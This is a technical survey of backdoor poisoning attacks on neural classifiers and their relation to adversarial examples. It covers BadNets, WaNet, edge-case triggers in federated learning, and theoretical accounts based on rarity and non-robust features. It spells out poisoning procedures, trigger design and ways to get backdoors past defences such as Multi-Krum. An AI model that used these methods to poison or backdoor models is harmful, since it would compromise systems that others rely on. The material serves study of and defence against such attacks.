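# Why pattern triggers and edge-case triggers both work in backdoor attacks, and how backdoors relate to adversarial examples

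## Backdoors, triggers and adversarial examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly to make a trained model misclassify it, without tampering with the model itself. In both cases, a feature that a person would ignore determines the output.

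Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the definitions are simplest there. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a probability for every label and returning the most probable one. Its output depends on its parameters $\theta$, numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability.

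Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, put the attacker's aim into a compact formula. With $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ for the target class, the label the attacker wants, a backdoored classifier satisfies

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(x)) = t$$

for clean inputs $x$ with correct label $y$. Two numbers measure how nearly a real model meets these conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target class. The success rate needs some care, because a clean ten-class model already sends about a tenth of a balanced test set to any given class, so images that belong to the target class should stay out of the count.

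### A poisoning run

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters across each image. When trained on clean data, the network classified 99.5% of digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident.

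They then picked a random share of the training images, made copies with the trigger added, gave each copy the label the attacker wanted, and retrained the network on the originals and the copies. This is dirty-label poisoning, because the copies carry wrong labels. The training set now held pairs of images that differed only in the corner but had different labels, and a network can fit such a pair only if its output depends on the corner. They did not change the network architecture or add a loss term for the backdoor.

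The trigger also worked on digits the network had never seen, which fitting the training images does not guarantee. Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. The error on clean test images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell slightly. At most 0.09% of the triggered images were not classified as the target digit. In a harder version, where the trigger was meant to make the network read every digit as the next one up, the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. Raising the share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable and predictions on clean images slightly less accurate. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

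The same procedure worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were Post-it-sized stickers of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and each made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network made the same error, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note on it. Average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

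Gu and colleagues also found filters that responded to the trigger in the first layer of the poisoned digit networks. The poisoned traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that far fewer poisoned images can be enough to backdoor face-recognition models. With a training set of about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the model or the rest of the data.

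A person who looks through the training set may notice a dirty label, such as a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. This makes the trigger harder to teach, because the network can learn the right label from the object in the picture and ignore the trigger. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), explains that some attackers therefore first distort the poisoned images to make their ordinary features less useful, so that the trigger is easier to learn than those features.

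### Kinds of trigger

The BadNets trigger is a patch that replaces a few pixels at a fixed place in the image. Chen and colleagues instead blended a whole second image $k$ into the input, $T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ sets how visible the added image is. A faint cartoon and faint random noise worked equally well as $k$. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training images, which a person might inspect, and raise it at test time to make the attack succeed more often.

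The WaNet trigger bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, using the same smooth displacement field for every image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored network had 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate. Human inspectors missed 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% of images with a patch. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the usual way tended to react to pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added images with other, random warps and correct labels to the training data. A network can therefore learn a different feature from the trigger the attacker designed.

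An input-dependent trigger changes from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to compute a separate pattern for each image, and they penalised the classifier whenever one image's pattern worked on another. On CIFAR-10, an image's own pattern triggered the backdoor 99.32% of the time. When an image carried another image's pattern, the classifier still labelled it correctly 88.16% of the time.

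Edge-case triggers are rare inputs used without alteration. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) poisoned a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours. For a digit classifier, they used sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled "1", in handwriting unlike that in the standard data. They define an edge-case set as any set of labelled examples whose inputs each have a probability of at most $p$ under the data distribution, for some small $p$. They exclude $p = 0$, reasoning that inputs which never occur naturally are easier for a defender to detect.

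Pattern triggers and edge-case triggers differ formally in what the attacker specifies. A pattern trigger is a function $T(x)$ that returns a triggered version of any photograph. This includes the input-dependent attack, which follows a fixed rule even though the pixels it changes vary. An edge-case trigger is a set $E$ of inputs, and the attacker wants $f(x) = t$ for every $x$ in $E$. No operation turns an arbitrary picture of a frog into a member of $E$.

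Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe both pixel-pattern triggers and what they call semantic triggers with a single yes-or-no test for whether an input has the backdoor feature. No natural input passes the test for a pixel pattern, so the attacker has to create inputs that do. Some natural inputs already pass the test for a semantic trigger, such as a particular name in a film review. They add that these must be a small fraction of all inputs. The normal task and the planted task assign different labels to each of them, so a common trigger would sharply lower clean accuracy. An edge-case trigger is a semantic trigger that is rare by definition.

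The distinction between pattern triggers and edge-case triggers is not sharp. Applying $T$ to every possible image also produces a set of inputs, and that set may be very rare in clean data, as images with a bright corner pixel are in MNIST. Chen and colleagues also describe an intermediate attack, whose trigger is one chosen face photograph and slightly noisy versions of it. Five poisoned images were enough for that attack, about a tenth of what their pattern triggers needed, and they attribute the difference to the narrower range of inputs the backdoor has to cover.

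### Adversarial examples

To find an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the parameters $\theta$ alone and searches over changes $\delta$ to one input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

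The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss on the correct label as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. This limit keeps the altered image close to the original. There are other ways to measure the size of a change, and the choice matters for comparisons with backdoors. For example, a trigger made of one bright pixel in a dark corner exceeds any small per-pixel limit, although it changes almost none of the image.

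This version of the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks the label in advance and looks for a change that makes the model output it by lowering the loss on that label. Backdoors can also be targeted or untargeted, but nearly all the ones described so far are targeted, so a fair comparison is with targeted adversarial examples.

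No formula gives the best $\delta$ for a neural network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a step takes a pixel beyond the budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted value. These steps repeat until the loss levels off, and the attacker may restart from other random points. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

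Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images. The searches ended at many different points, but with nearly equal losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. This evidence covers only gradient-based searches, so it does not rule out stronger adversarial examples that those searches fail to find.

Adversarial training uses PGD as a defence. At each training step, PGD alters the current batch of images to raise the loss, and the network then updates its parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. Training therefore chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of the maximum above. The protection applies to the changes in $S$. Mądry and colleagues used this method to obtain more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks, and larger networks did better than small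 ones.

An ordinary adversarial change is computed for one image, so each new image needs a new search. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change $v$ that works on most images. The size of $v$ must stay below a limit, and adding $v$ must change the model's label for at least a share $1-\delta$ of natural images, where $\delta$ is now a small number rather than a perturbation. They built $v$ by going through 10,000 images and, whenever $v$ did not yet change an image's label, adding the smallest further change that would. On six networks of the time, one barely visible $v$ per network changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 images not used in the search. Although the search did not target any particular label, the new labels were concentrated among a few dominant ones.

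### How the two attacks compare

At test time, a universal perturbation looks much like a pattern trigger, since $T(x) = x + v$ makes the same change to every input. The two attacks differ in what happens before test time.

| Attack | What the attacker changes before deployment | What the attacker changes at test time | Who settles the form of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern backdoor | Training data, training code or parameters | Any input, by the rule $T$ | The attacker, before training |
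| Edge-case backdoor | Training data, training code or parameters | Nothing | The attacker, among rare natural inputs |
| Adversarial example | Nothing | One input, after a search | The search, given the model |
| Universal perturbation | Nothing | Any input, by adding $v$ | The search, given the model |

Li and colleagues distinguish three common settings for backdoor attacks, which give the attacker different levels of access. A supplier of training data controls only the data, a hired training platform controls the data and the training procedure, and a supplier of finished models controls everything until the model is used. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add an attacker who contributes some of the training code but never sees the data or the finished model.

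Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call pattern backdoors weaker versions of universal perturbations, because the attacker has to change both the model and the input. Changing the model, however, lets the attacker choose the trigger. Chen and colleagues used ordinary shop-bought glasses as a trigger, and anyone who wore that pair could pass as the target person. Earlier adversarial glasses worked on face recognition without any poisoning, but each wearer needed a specially designed pair. An edge-case attacker has less choice, because the backdoor works only on inputs of the chosen kind, but doesn't have to alter anything at test time.

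The rest of this reference covers two questions. The first is why such different triggers both work. A patch adds the same few pixels to every poisoned image, so a network could plausibly learn to detect them. Photographs of Southwest planes share no fixed set of pixels and resemble the correctly labelled aeroplanes in the training data, yet a network can learn to classify them as trucks and still recognise other planes. The second question is whether backdoors and adversarial examples have a common cause. Although poisoning creates backdoors and adversarial examples occur even in unpoisoned models, both may depend on the same property of how networks learn from data.

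## The view that triggers work because they are rare

Clean training examples constrain a classifier only in the regions where they occur. In a low-density region, where clean data are very rare, two classifiers can give opposite labels and still have almost the same clean accuracy. An attacker can therefore teach a model a false rule for such a region with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On this view, unaltered pictures of Southwest planes work as a trigger because CIFAR-10 has none. A yellow sticker works because adding it makes any image rare; stop signs in clean photographs, for example, almost never carry one.

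Bayes' rule puts the argument into numbers. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training examples carry both the trigger and the target class. Let $p_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the density of clean inputs at a point $x$, and $p_{\text{trig}}(x)$ the density of triggered inputs. The share of poisoned examples among all training examples near $x$ is then

$$s(x) = \frac{\rho\, p_{\text{trig}}(x)}{\rho\, p_{\text{trig}}(x) + (1-\rho)\, p_{\text{clean}}(x)}.$$

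If $s(x)$ is close to 1, nearly all training examples near $x$ have the target class, so a classifier that fits them will output it. If $s(x)$ is close to 0, the classifier will output the correct class. A tiny $\rho$ is enough as long as clean inputs are even rarer than poisoned ones where triggered inputs lie. A common feature makes a poor trigger because the clean examples that have it outnumber the poisoned ones.

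### One trigger that is both a pattern and an edge case

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, always equals the class label, which is $-1$ or $+1$. The second, $x_2$, is noise that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 in both classes. A classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1$ makes no errors.

The attacker's trigger adds 0.1 to $x_2$, which is only a twentieth of the distance between the two classes but ten standard deviations of $x_2$. A clean input reaches $x_2 = 0.1$ about once in $10^{23}$ draws. The attacker adds the trigger to examples of class $-1$, labels them $+1$, and puts them in the training data. A classifier can fit them by predicting the sign of the score $x_1 + 20x_2$. A typical clean input of class $-1$ has a score of $-1$. The trigger raises its score to $-1 + 20 \times 0.1 = +1$, so the predicted label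 changes.

The clean noise in this score has a standard deviation of $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. The poisoned classifier gets a clean input wrong only if the input lies at least five standard deviations from the mean, which happens about three times in 10 million. A test on 10,000 clean inputs would have a 0.3% chance of revealing even one such error.

Other weights on $x_2$ work too. For the score $x_1 + w x_2$, the normal distribution gives these rates:

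| Weight $w$ | Clean inputs misclassified | Triggered inputs of class $-1$ labelled $+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 10 | Practically none | 50% |
| 15 | Fewer than 1 in 10 billion | 99.96% |
| 20 | About 3 in 10 million | All but about 3 in 10 million |
| 40 | 0.6% | Practically all |
| 100 | 16% | Practically all |

With weights between about 15 and 25, the attack almost always succeeds and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect it. Only very large weights noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because they amplify the noise in those inputs as well as the trigger.

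The formula for $s(x)$ shows that this takes little poison. If 1% of the class $-1$ examples carry the trigger, poisoned examples outnumber clean ones wherever $x_2$ is above 0.055. Chen and colleagues poisoned about one image in 12,000 in face recognition. At that share, the threshold rises only to 0.059, still far below the typical triggered value of 0.1.

The trigger is a pattern because one rule adds it to any input. It is also an edge case because inputs with $x_2$ near 0.1 have a tiny but positive probability under the clean distribution. A natural input in this range would activate the backdoor without any change. The two kinds of trigger therefore differ in how the attacker obtains the input, by altering an ordinary one or by searching for an unusual one, but the classifier receives the same numbers in both cases.

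Many real patches never appear in clean data. No clean MNIST digit has a bright pixel in the corner that Gu and colleagues used, so the probability $p$ of their triggered digits is zero. The definition of edge cases excludes $p = 0$ only because such inputs are easier to detect, which does not affect learning. A model can adopt the false rule at least as easily when no clean example contradicts it as when a few do. The low-density argument therefore applies to a corner patch, even though the patch does not meet the formal definition of an edge case.

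### Edge cases in federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with many separate users, called clients. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients, each trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results.

An attacker who controls a few clients can train on poisoned data, but averaging mixes the attacker's model with many honest ones. Earlier studies had found that plain data poisoning fails for this reason. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues showed that it can succeed when the trigger is an edge case, even if the attacker controls only 0.5% to 1% of the clients. Their CIFAR-10 experiment with the Southwest planes had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and their digit experiment with Swedish sevens from the ARDIS collection had 3,383. They also planted backdoors with photographs of people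 in traditional dress, tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, and sentences about Athens.

They needed to check that such inputs are rare. For continuous data, the limit $p$ in their definition can only apply to a density, because every single point has probability zero. Density over raw pixels is hard to estimate, so they ran images through a trained digit classifier, collected the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and fitted a mixture of normal distributions to them, with one component per class. The ordinary MNIST digits had a much higher estimated density than the ARDIS digits. "Rare" here means rare in terms of the features that a trained network computes, and another network's features might give a different ranking of the same images.

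The attack also depended on the attacker's mix of training data. The backdoor was weak when the attacker trained on too few Southwest planes among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and also when the attacker trained on Southwest planes alone. The attack worked well when more than half of the attacker's data were edge cases and the rest were clean. A plausible reason is that a client with only planes labelled "truck" can fit its data by predicting "truck" for everything, and the honest clients' training then undoes this change. Clean examples force the attacker's model to restrict the false label to the planes.

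In the experiment most relevant to rarity, Wang and colleagues varied whether the attacker held all, half or a tenth of the edge cases. The rest went to honest clients with correct labels. In all five tasks the attack became less effective as honest clients received more, although it was still fairly strong with an even split. The researchers suggest that training on the correct labels erases the backdoor. The low-density argument implies this, since correctly labelled planes raise $p_{\text{clean}}$ where the attacker needs it to be low. However, the experiment also reduces the amount of poison, because every edge case given to an honest client is one that the attacker no longer has.

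Defences against the attack also affected honest clients. Krum keeps only the client update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several. Both blocked the plain poisoning attack on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues then divided the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients, and Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one from an honest client with these planes, but only when several such clients took part in the same round. Another defence, adding random noise to the averaged model, weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy, more on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

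In a separate run, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW, another airline that does not appear in CIFAR-10. Krum rejected this client along with the attacker, and the shared model then performed poorly on WOW planes. Without Krum, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor. Krum compares clients' updates, and unusual data produces an unusual update whether its labels are right or wrong. The remaining clients have no planes from either airline, so there is no way to tell from their data which client's labels are wrong.

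### How much room clean data leave

A model also needs spare capacity to hold a false rule alongside the true one. Wang and colleagues found that the Southwest backdoor was easier to plant in a wider version of their image network and harder in one half as wide. Smaller text classifiers were also harder to attack, but worse at their normal task.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave an exact definition of this spare capacity. They consider a problem with two classes, a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that the learner can choose from, and a correct classifier $h^*$ in that collection. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

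$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. In other words, the learner can put any label on these sets and still be right on clean data with probability 1. For a backdoor, the sets that matter are those the attacker can produce by adding a permitted trigger to the inputs of one class. Manoj and Blum proved that an attack can succeed if the capacity for such sets is at least one, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once.

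Suppose a linear classifier's inputs have $d$ coordinates but clean data fill only an $s$-dimensional subspace. Any weight on a direction perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on clean inputs, so the attacker can use that direction for a trigger, and the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and the classes are well separated, even a random direction works with high probability, so the attacker does not need to know where the clean data lie. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that faint random noise worked as well as a cartoon, although their networks were not linear.

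The number of poisoned examples the proof requires depends on the richness of $\mathcal{H}$ and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the clean training set grows.

The capacity can also be zero. This happens for linear classifiers through the origin when clean data fill a convex region without gaps, because any such classifier other than the correct one mislabels a wedge that contains clean data. But the capacity can be above zero even without gaps. Manoj and Blum also consider numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with classifiers whose label may change more often than the true label does. Each extra pair of label changes lets a classifier mislabel a single point, which has probability zero.

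Exact agreement on clean data is a strict condition. In the two-coordinate example, the normal distribution of $x_2$ has no empty regions, so a triggered input could also be a clean one. The capacity for that trigger is therefore zero, and by the theorem no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's definition of success. Yet the poisoned classifier errs on only three clean inputs in 10 million. If $x_2$ always stayed within five standard deviations of its mean, the same classifier would make no errors and the capacity would be at least one. The definition therefore covers triggers that place inputs in empty regions but excludes those that use nearly empty regions, where edge cases lie.

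Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) focus on distance instead. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, they hypothesize that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data has little effect on predictions for the original data, provided that the two sets are far apart. They derived this hypothesis from kernel methods, which predict a label from the labels of training examples and give nearby examples more weight, and ran experiments with neural networks on standard image data to support it.

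In the two-coordinate example, suppose a kernel method weights each training example by its distance from the input, using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A training example that differs from the input only by 0.1 in $x_2$ then gets about four millionths of the weight of one at the same point as the input. The poisoned examples therefore barely affect predictions for clean inputs, but they dominate predictions for inputs close to them.

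Tail probabilities give a more precise version of this idea. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a trigger that adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to the input. Let $h(r)$ be the larger of two probabilities, one for each class, that a clean input lies at least $r$ from its class mean along the direction of $\eta$. Let $R$ be the average error of the trained model compared with the best possible predictions on the poisoned data. For a loss that measures the absolute difference between probabilities, their upper bounds have the form

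$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R + C\,h(\|\eta\|/4)}{1-\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R + C\,h(\|\eta\|/4)}{\rho},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bounds also require the trigger to be long enough if it points along the line between the class means. The term with $h$ measures how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. In the two-coordinate example, a quarter of the trigger's length is 0.025, or 2.5 standard deviations, and $h$ is 1.2%. The true error is far smaller, so the bound is loose. The paper also gives lower bounds, by which the error cannot vanish if clean inputs are reasonably common where the trigger puts its inputs.

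Under both sets of bounds, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the density of clean data falls off fastest. If each class follows a normal distribution, this is the direction in which the data vary least. Wang and colleagues varied the trigger's angle and length in a simulation with two such classes. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, which was perpendicular to the line between the class means. Longer triggers produced smaller errors on both clean and triggered inputs.

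The necessary trigger length depends on the number of training examples $n$. An attack counts as successful only if the poisoned model's errors shrink as fast as a clean model's, typically like a power of $1/n$. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks like $e^{-c\|\eta\|^2}$ for some constant $c$, so $\|\eta\|^2$ has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$, and the length $\|\eta\|$ in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. This growth is slow, so a trigger for a million training examples needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as one for a thousand.

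If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for invisible triggers, since high-dimensional data such as images often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. But the result assumes that the learner can make a sharp enough distinction. In the two-coordinate example, a trigger of length $\ell$ changes the label of a typical input only if the weight on $x_2$ is above $1/\ell$. A trigger a hundred times smaller needs a weight a hundred times larger, and ordinary training may never produce a weight that large.

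### Triggers that look ordinary

If rarity makes a trigger work, a common feature should make a bad trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested backdoors in federated learning with triggers meant to look ordinary. One task was to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and each held 300 photographs to which an image-editing model had added sunglasses, all labelled "black hair". The other task used traffic signs, and the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign.

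With plain averaging and ordinary training on a mix of clean and triggered images, the sunglasses worked on 77.2% of test images in one network and 91.6% in another. The blue cap worked on 96.6% of stop signs. Clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of what the honest clients achieved on their own. Herath and colleagues then added terms to the malicious clients' loss that keep their models close to the shared one and push apart the internal representations of clean and triggered versions of an image. This made the largest difference against Multi-Krum, where success with sunglasses rose from 52.1% to 84.5% in the first network, while clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.5%. They conclude that natural-looking triggers alone are not enough to get past defences reliably.

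These results may be compatible with the rarity view, even though people in photographs often wear sunglasses. Herath and colleagues call their triggers in-distribution because they look plausible, but they do not report how many clean training images contain sunglasses. The malicious clients contributed 600 triggered faces to a task with 8,000 training images. If the clean set had far fewer than 600 faces with sunglasses and lighter hair, $s(x)$ would still be high for the triggered images. The low-density argument requires that poisoned examples outnumber clean ones with the same feature, and a moderately common trigger can meet this condition if the attacker supplies enough poison.

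The image-editing model may also have left traces that clean photographs lack. Nguyen and Tran found a similar problem with WaNet, where networks reacted to pixel-level traces of the warping. The triggered test images came from the same editing process as the training images, so the reported success rates cannot rule out that the network responded to these traces rather than to the sunglasses. Unedited photographs of people wearing sunglasses would be a better test.

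### Why a model learns the false rule

Rarity explains why a model can hold a false rule with little loss of accuracy, but not why training produces that rule. Much of the theory assumes that it does. Manoj and Blum define their learner as one that minimises the number of training errors. Their guarantee also requires a number of poisoned examples that grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many points a collection of classifiers can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is at least on the order of the number of parameters, so the guarantee can require millions of poisoned images, whereas Chen and colleagues needed about 50.

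The bounds of Wang and colleagues have a similar gap. To conclude that an attack succeeds, they assume that the learner fits the poisoned data about as well as it would fit clean data. Their bound on triggered inputs also divides by the poisoned fraction $\rho$, which multiplies the ordinary error by 12,000 when one image in 12,000 is poisoned. The bound is then too large to limit anything. They don't establish when an attack succeeds as $\rho$ approaches zero.

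Extending the two-coordinate example shows that whether a classifier learns the false rule depends on the type of classifier as well as on how rare triggered inputs are. Suppose each input has 3,000 more coordinates, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, filled with independent noise of the same size as the noise in $x_2$. The trigger still moves $x_2$ by ten standard deviations, so triggered inputs are as rare as before. But two random inputs of the same class now lie about 0.77 apart because of the noise, and the trigger adds less than 1% to that distance. If there are 10,000 training examples of class $-1$ and 1% of them carry the trigger, the nearest neighbour of a new triggered input is usually a clean example with the correct label. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour will therefore mostly ignore the trigger, while a linear classifier can still reliably learn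 the false rule by putting a large weight on $x_2$.

The kernel argument behind the adaptability hypothesis has the same weakness here because it relies on distances. More data would help, but very slowly. Wang and colleagues cite an error for kernel and nearest-neighbour methods that typically shrinks like $n^{-2/(p+2)}$ for $n$ examples with $p$ coordinates. With 3,000 coordinates, a million examples would reduce this quantity by less than 1%. This case is extreme, because real images have far more structure than independent noise. Still, a triggered photograph of a frog shares most of its pixels with the clean version and may share only the patch with a poisoned photograph of a ship. To generalise from the ship to the frog, a network has to treat the patch as more important than the rest of the image.

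Nguyen and Tran's input-dependent attack is another reason to doubt that rarity decides the label. A photograph with a pattern computed for another photograph is about as unnatural as one with its own pattern, but their network labelled most of the mismatched images correctly because training had penalised it for reacting to them. Rarity allowed the network to learn either label, and the training examples determined which one it learned.

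Wang and colleagues also measured how a patch's brightness affects the attack. They put a small square in the lower-right corner of 5% of the training images and varied its pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives clean accuracy and the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the target class.

| Pixel value | MNIST, clean | MNIST, triggered | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, triggered |
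|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

They take these results to support their theory because larger triggers worked better. The lower clean accuracy with faint patches also fits, because a poisoned image that barely differs from a clean one gives the network conflicting labels. The MNIST results are harder to reconcile with the claim that a trigger of any size succeeds in a direction where clean data do not vary. The corner is almost always black in clean digits, so a patch with a pixel value of 1 is about as rare in MNIST as one with a value of 30. Yet the fainter patch worked on only 72% of digits and considerably lowered the network's clean accuracy. Two triggers can therefore be equally rare but differ greatly in how well a network learns them.

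Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found that backdoors make the decision function smoother around triggered inputs. If the network were using spare capacity to memorise each poisoned image as an exception, its output should change abruptly near those images. The smoothness suggests that the network instead learns a broad rule that gives one simple feature a great deal of influence. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that such a planted feature can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring one without assumptions about the structure of the data.

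## The view that triggers work because they are reliable features

In poisoned training data, the trigger predicts the target class almost perfectly. If 500 training images contain a yellow square and all are labeled "truck", a classifier that predicts "truck" whenever it detects the square makes no errors on those images. Training lowers the loss by using features that predict the labels, whether those features occur naturally or were added by an attacker. On this view, a trigger works because poisoning makes it a reliable feature. That would explain why the classifier learns the false rule that a yellow square means "truck", which the trigger's rarity alone does not explain.

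### Features that people do not notice

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data, which networks use and people do not notice. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws of the network or accidents of a limited training set.

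They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is also robust if the correlation remains when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, g(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad\text{(robust)}.$$

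A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any correlation with the label helps lower the loss. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on non-robust features.

To separate the two kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the robust set, they took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image $x$, adjusted the pixels of another randomly chosen image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer nearly matched those for $x$. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$. The starting image had no connection with that label, so the features that predicted it were mainly those the robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good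 accuracy on both clean and adversarially altered test images. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. A classifier trained on this non-robust set was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Both results held for classifiers with a different architecture from the network used to build the training set.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on a set of images that looked entirely mislabelled to a person. They chose a new label $t$ for each training image, altered the image slightly with a targeted adversarial attack until an ordinary network classified it as $t$, and labelled the altered image $t$. They tested the new networks on unaltered images with correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection.

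| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might have the label "cat", so a network that relied on the visible animal would do worse than random guessing on the test images. An accuracy of 43.7% on ten classes means the adversarial changes towards "cat" contained something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that does not exploit such features.

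Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how useful these features are. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that learn from images without labels, and measured how well a simple classifier worked on each network's internal representation. Under the least favourable of the four methods, the non-robust images retained 31% of the original images' accuracy, and the robust images retained 79%. The classifier trained on the robust set also had only limited robustness against stronger attacks. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which is useful to a network that learns from labels but conveys little otherwise. Their results limit what non-robust features reveal about images, but backdoor attacks usually target networks that do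 learn from labels.

### Adversarial examples as interference

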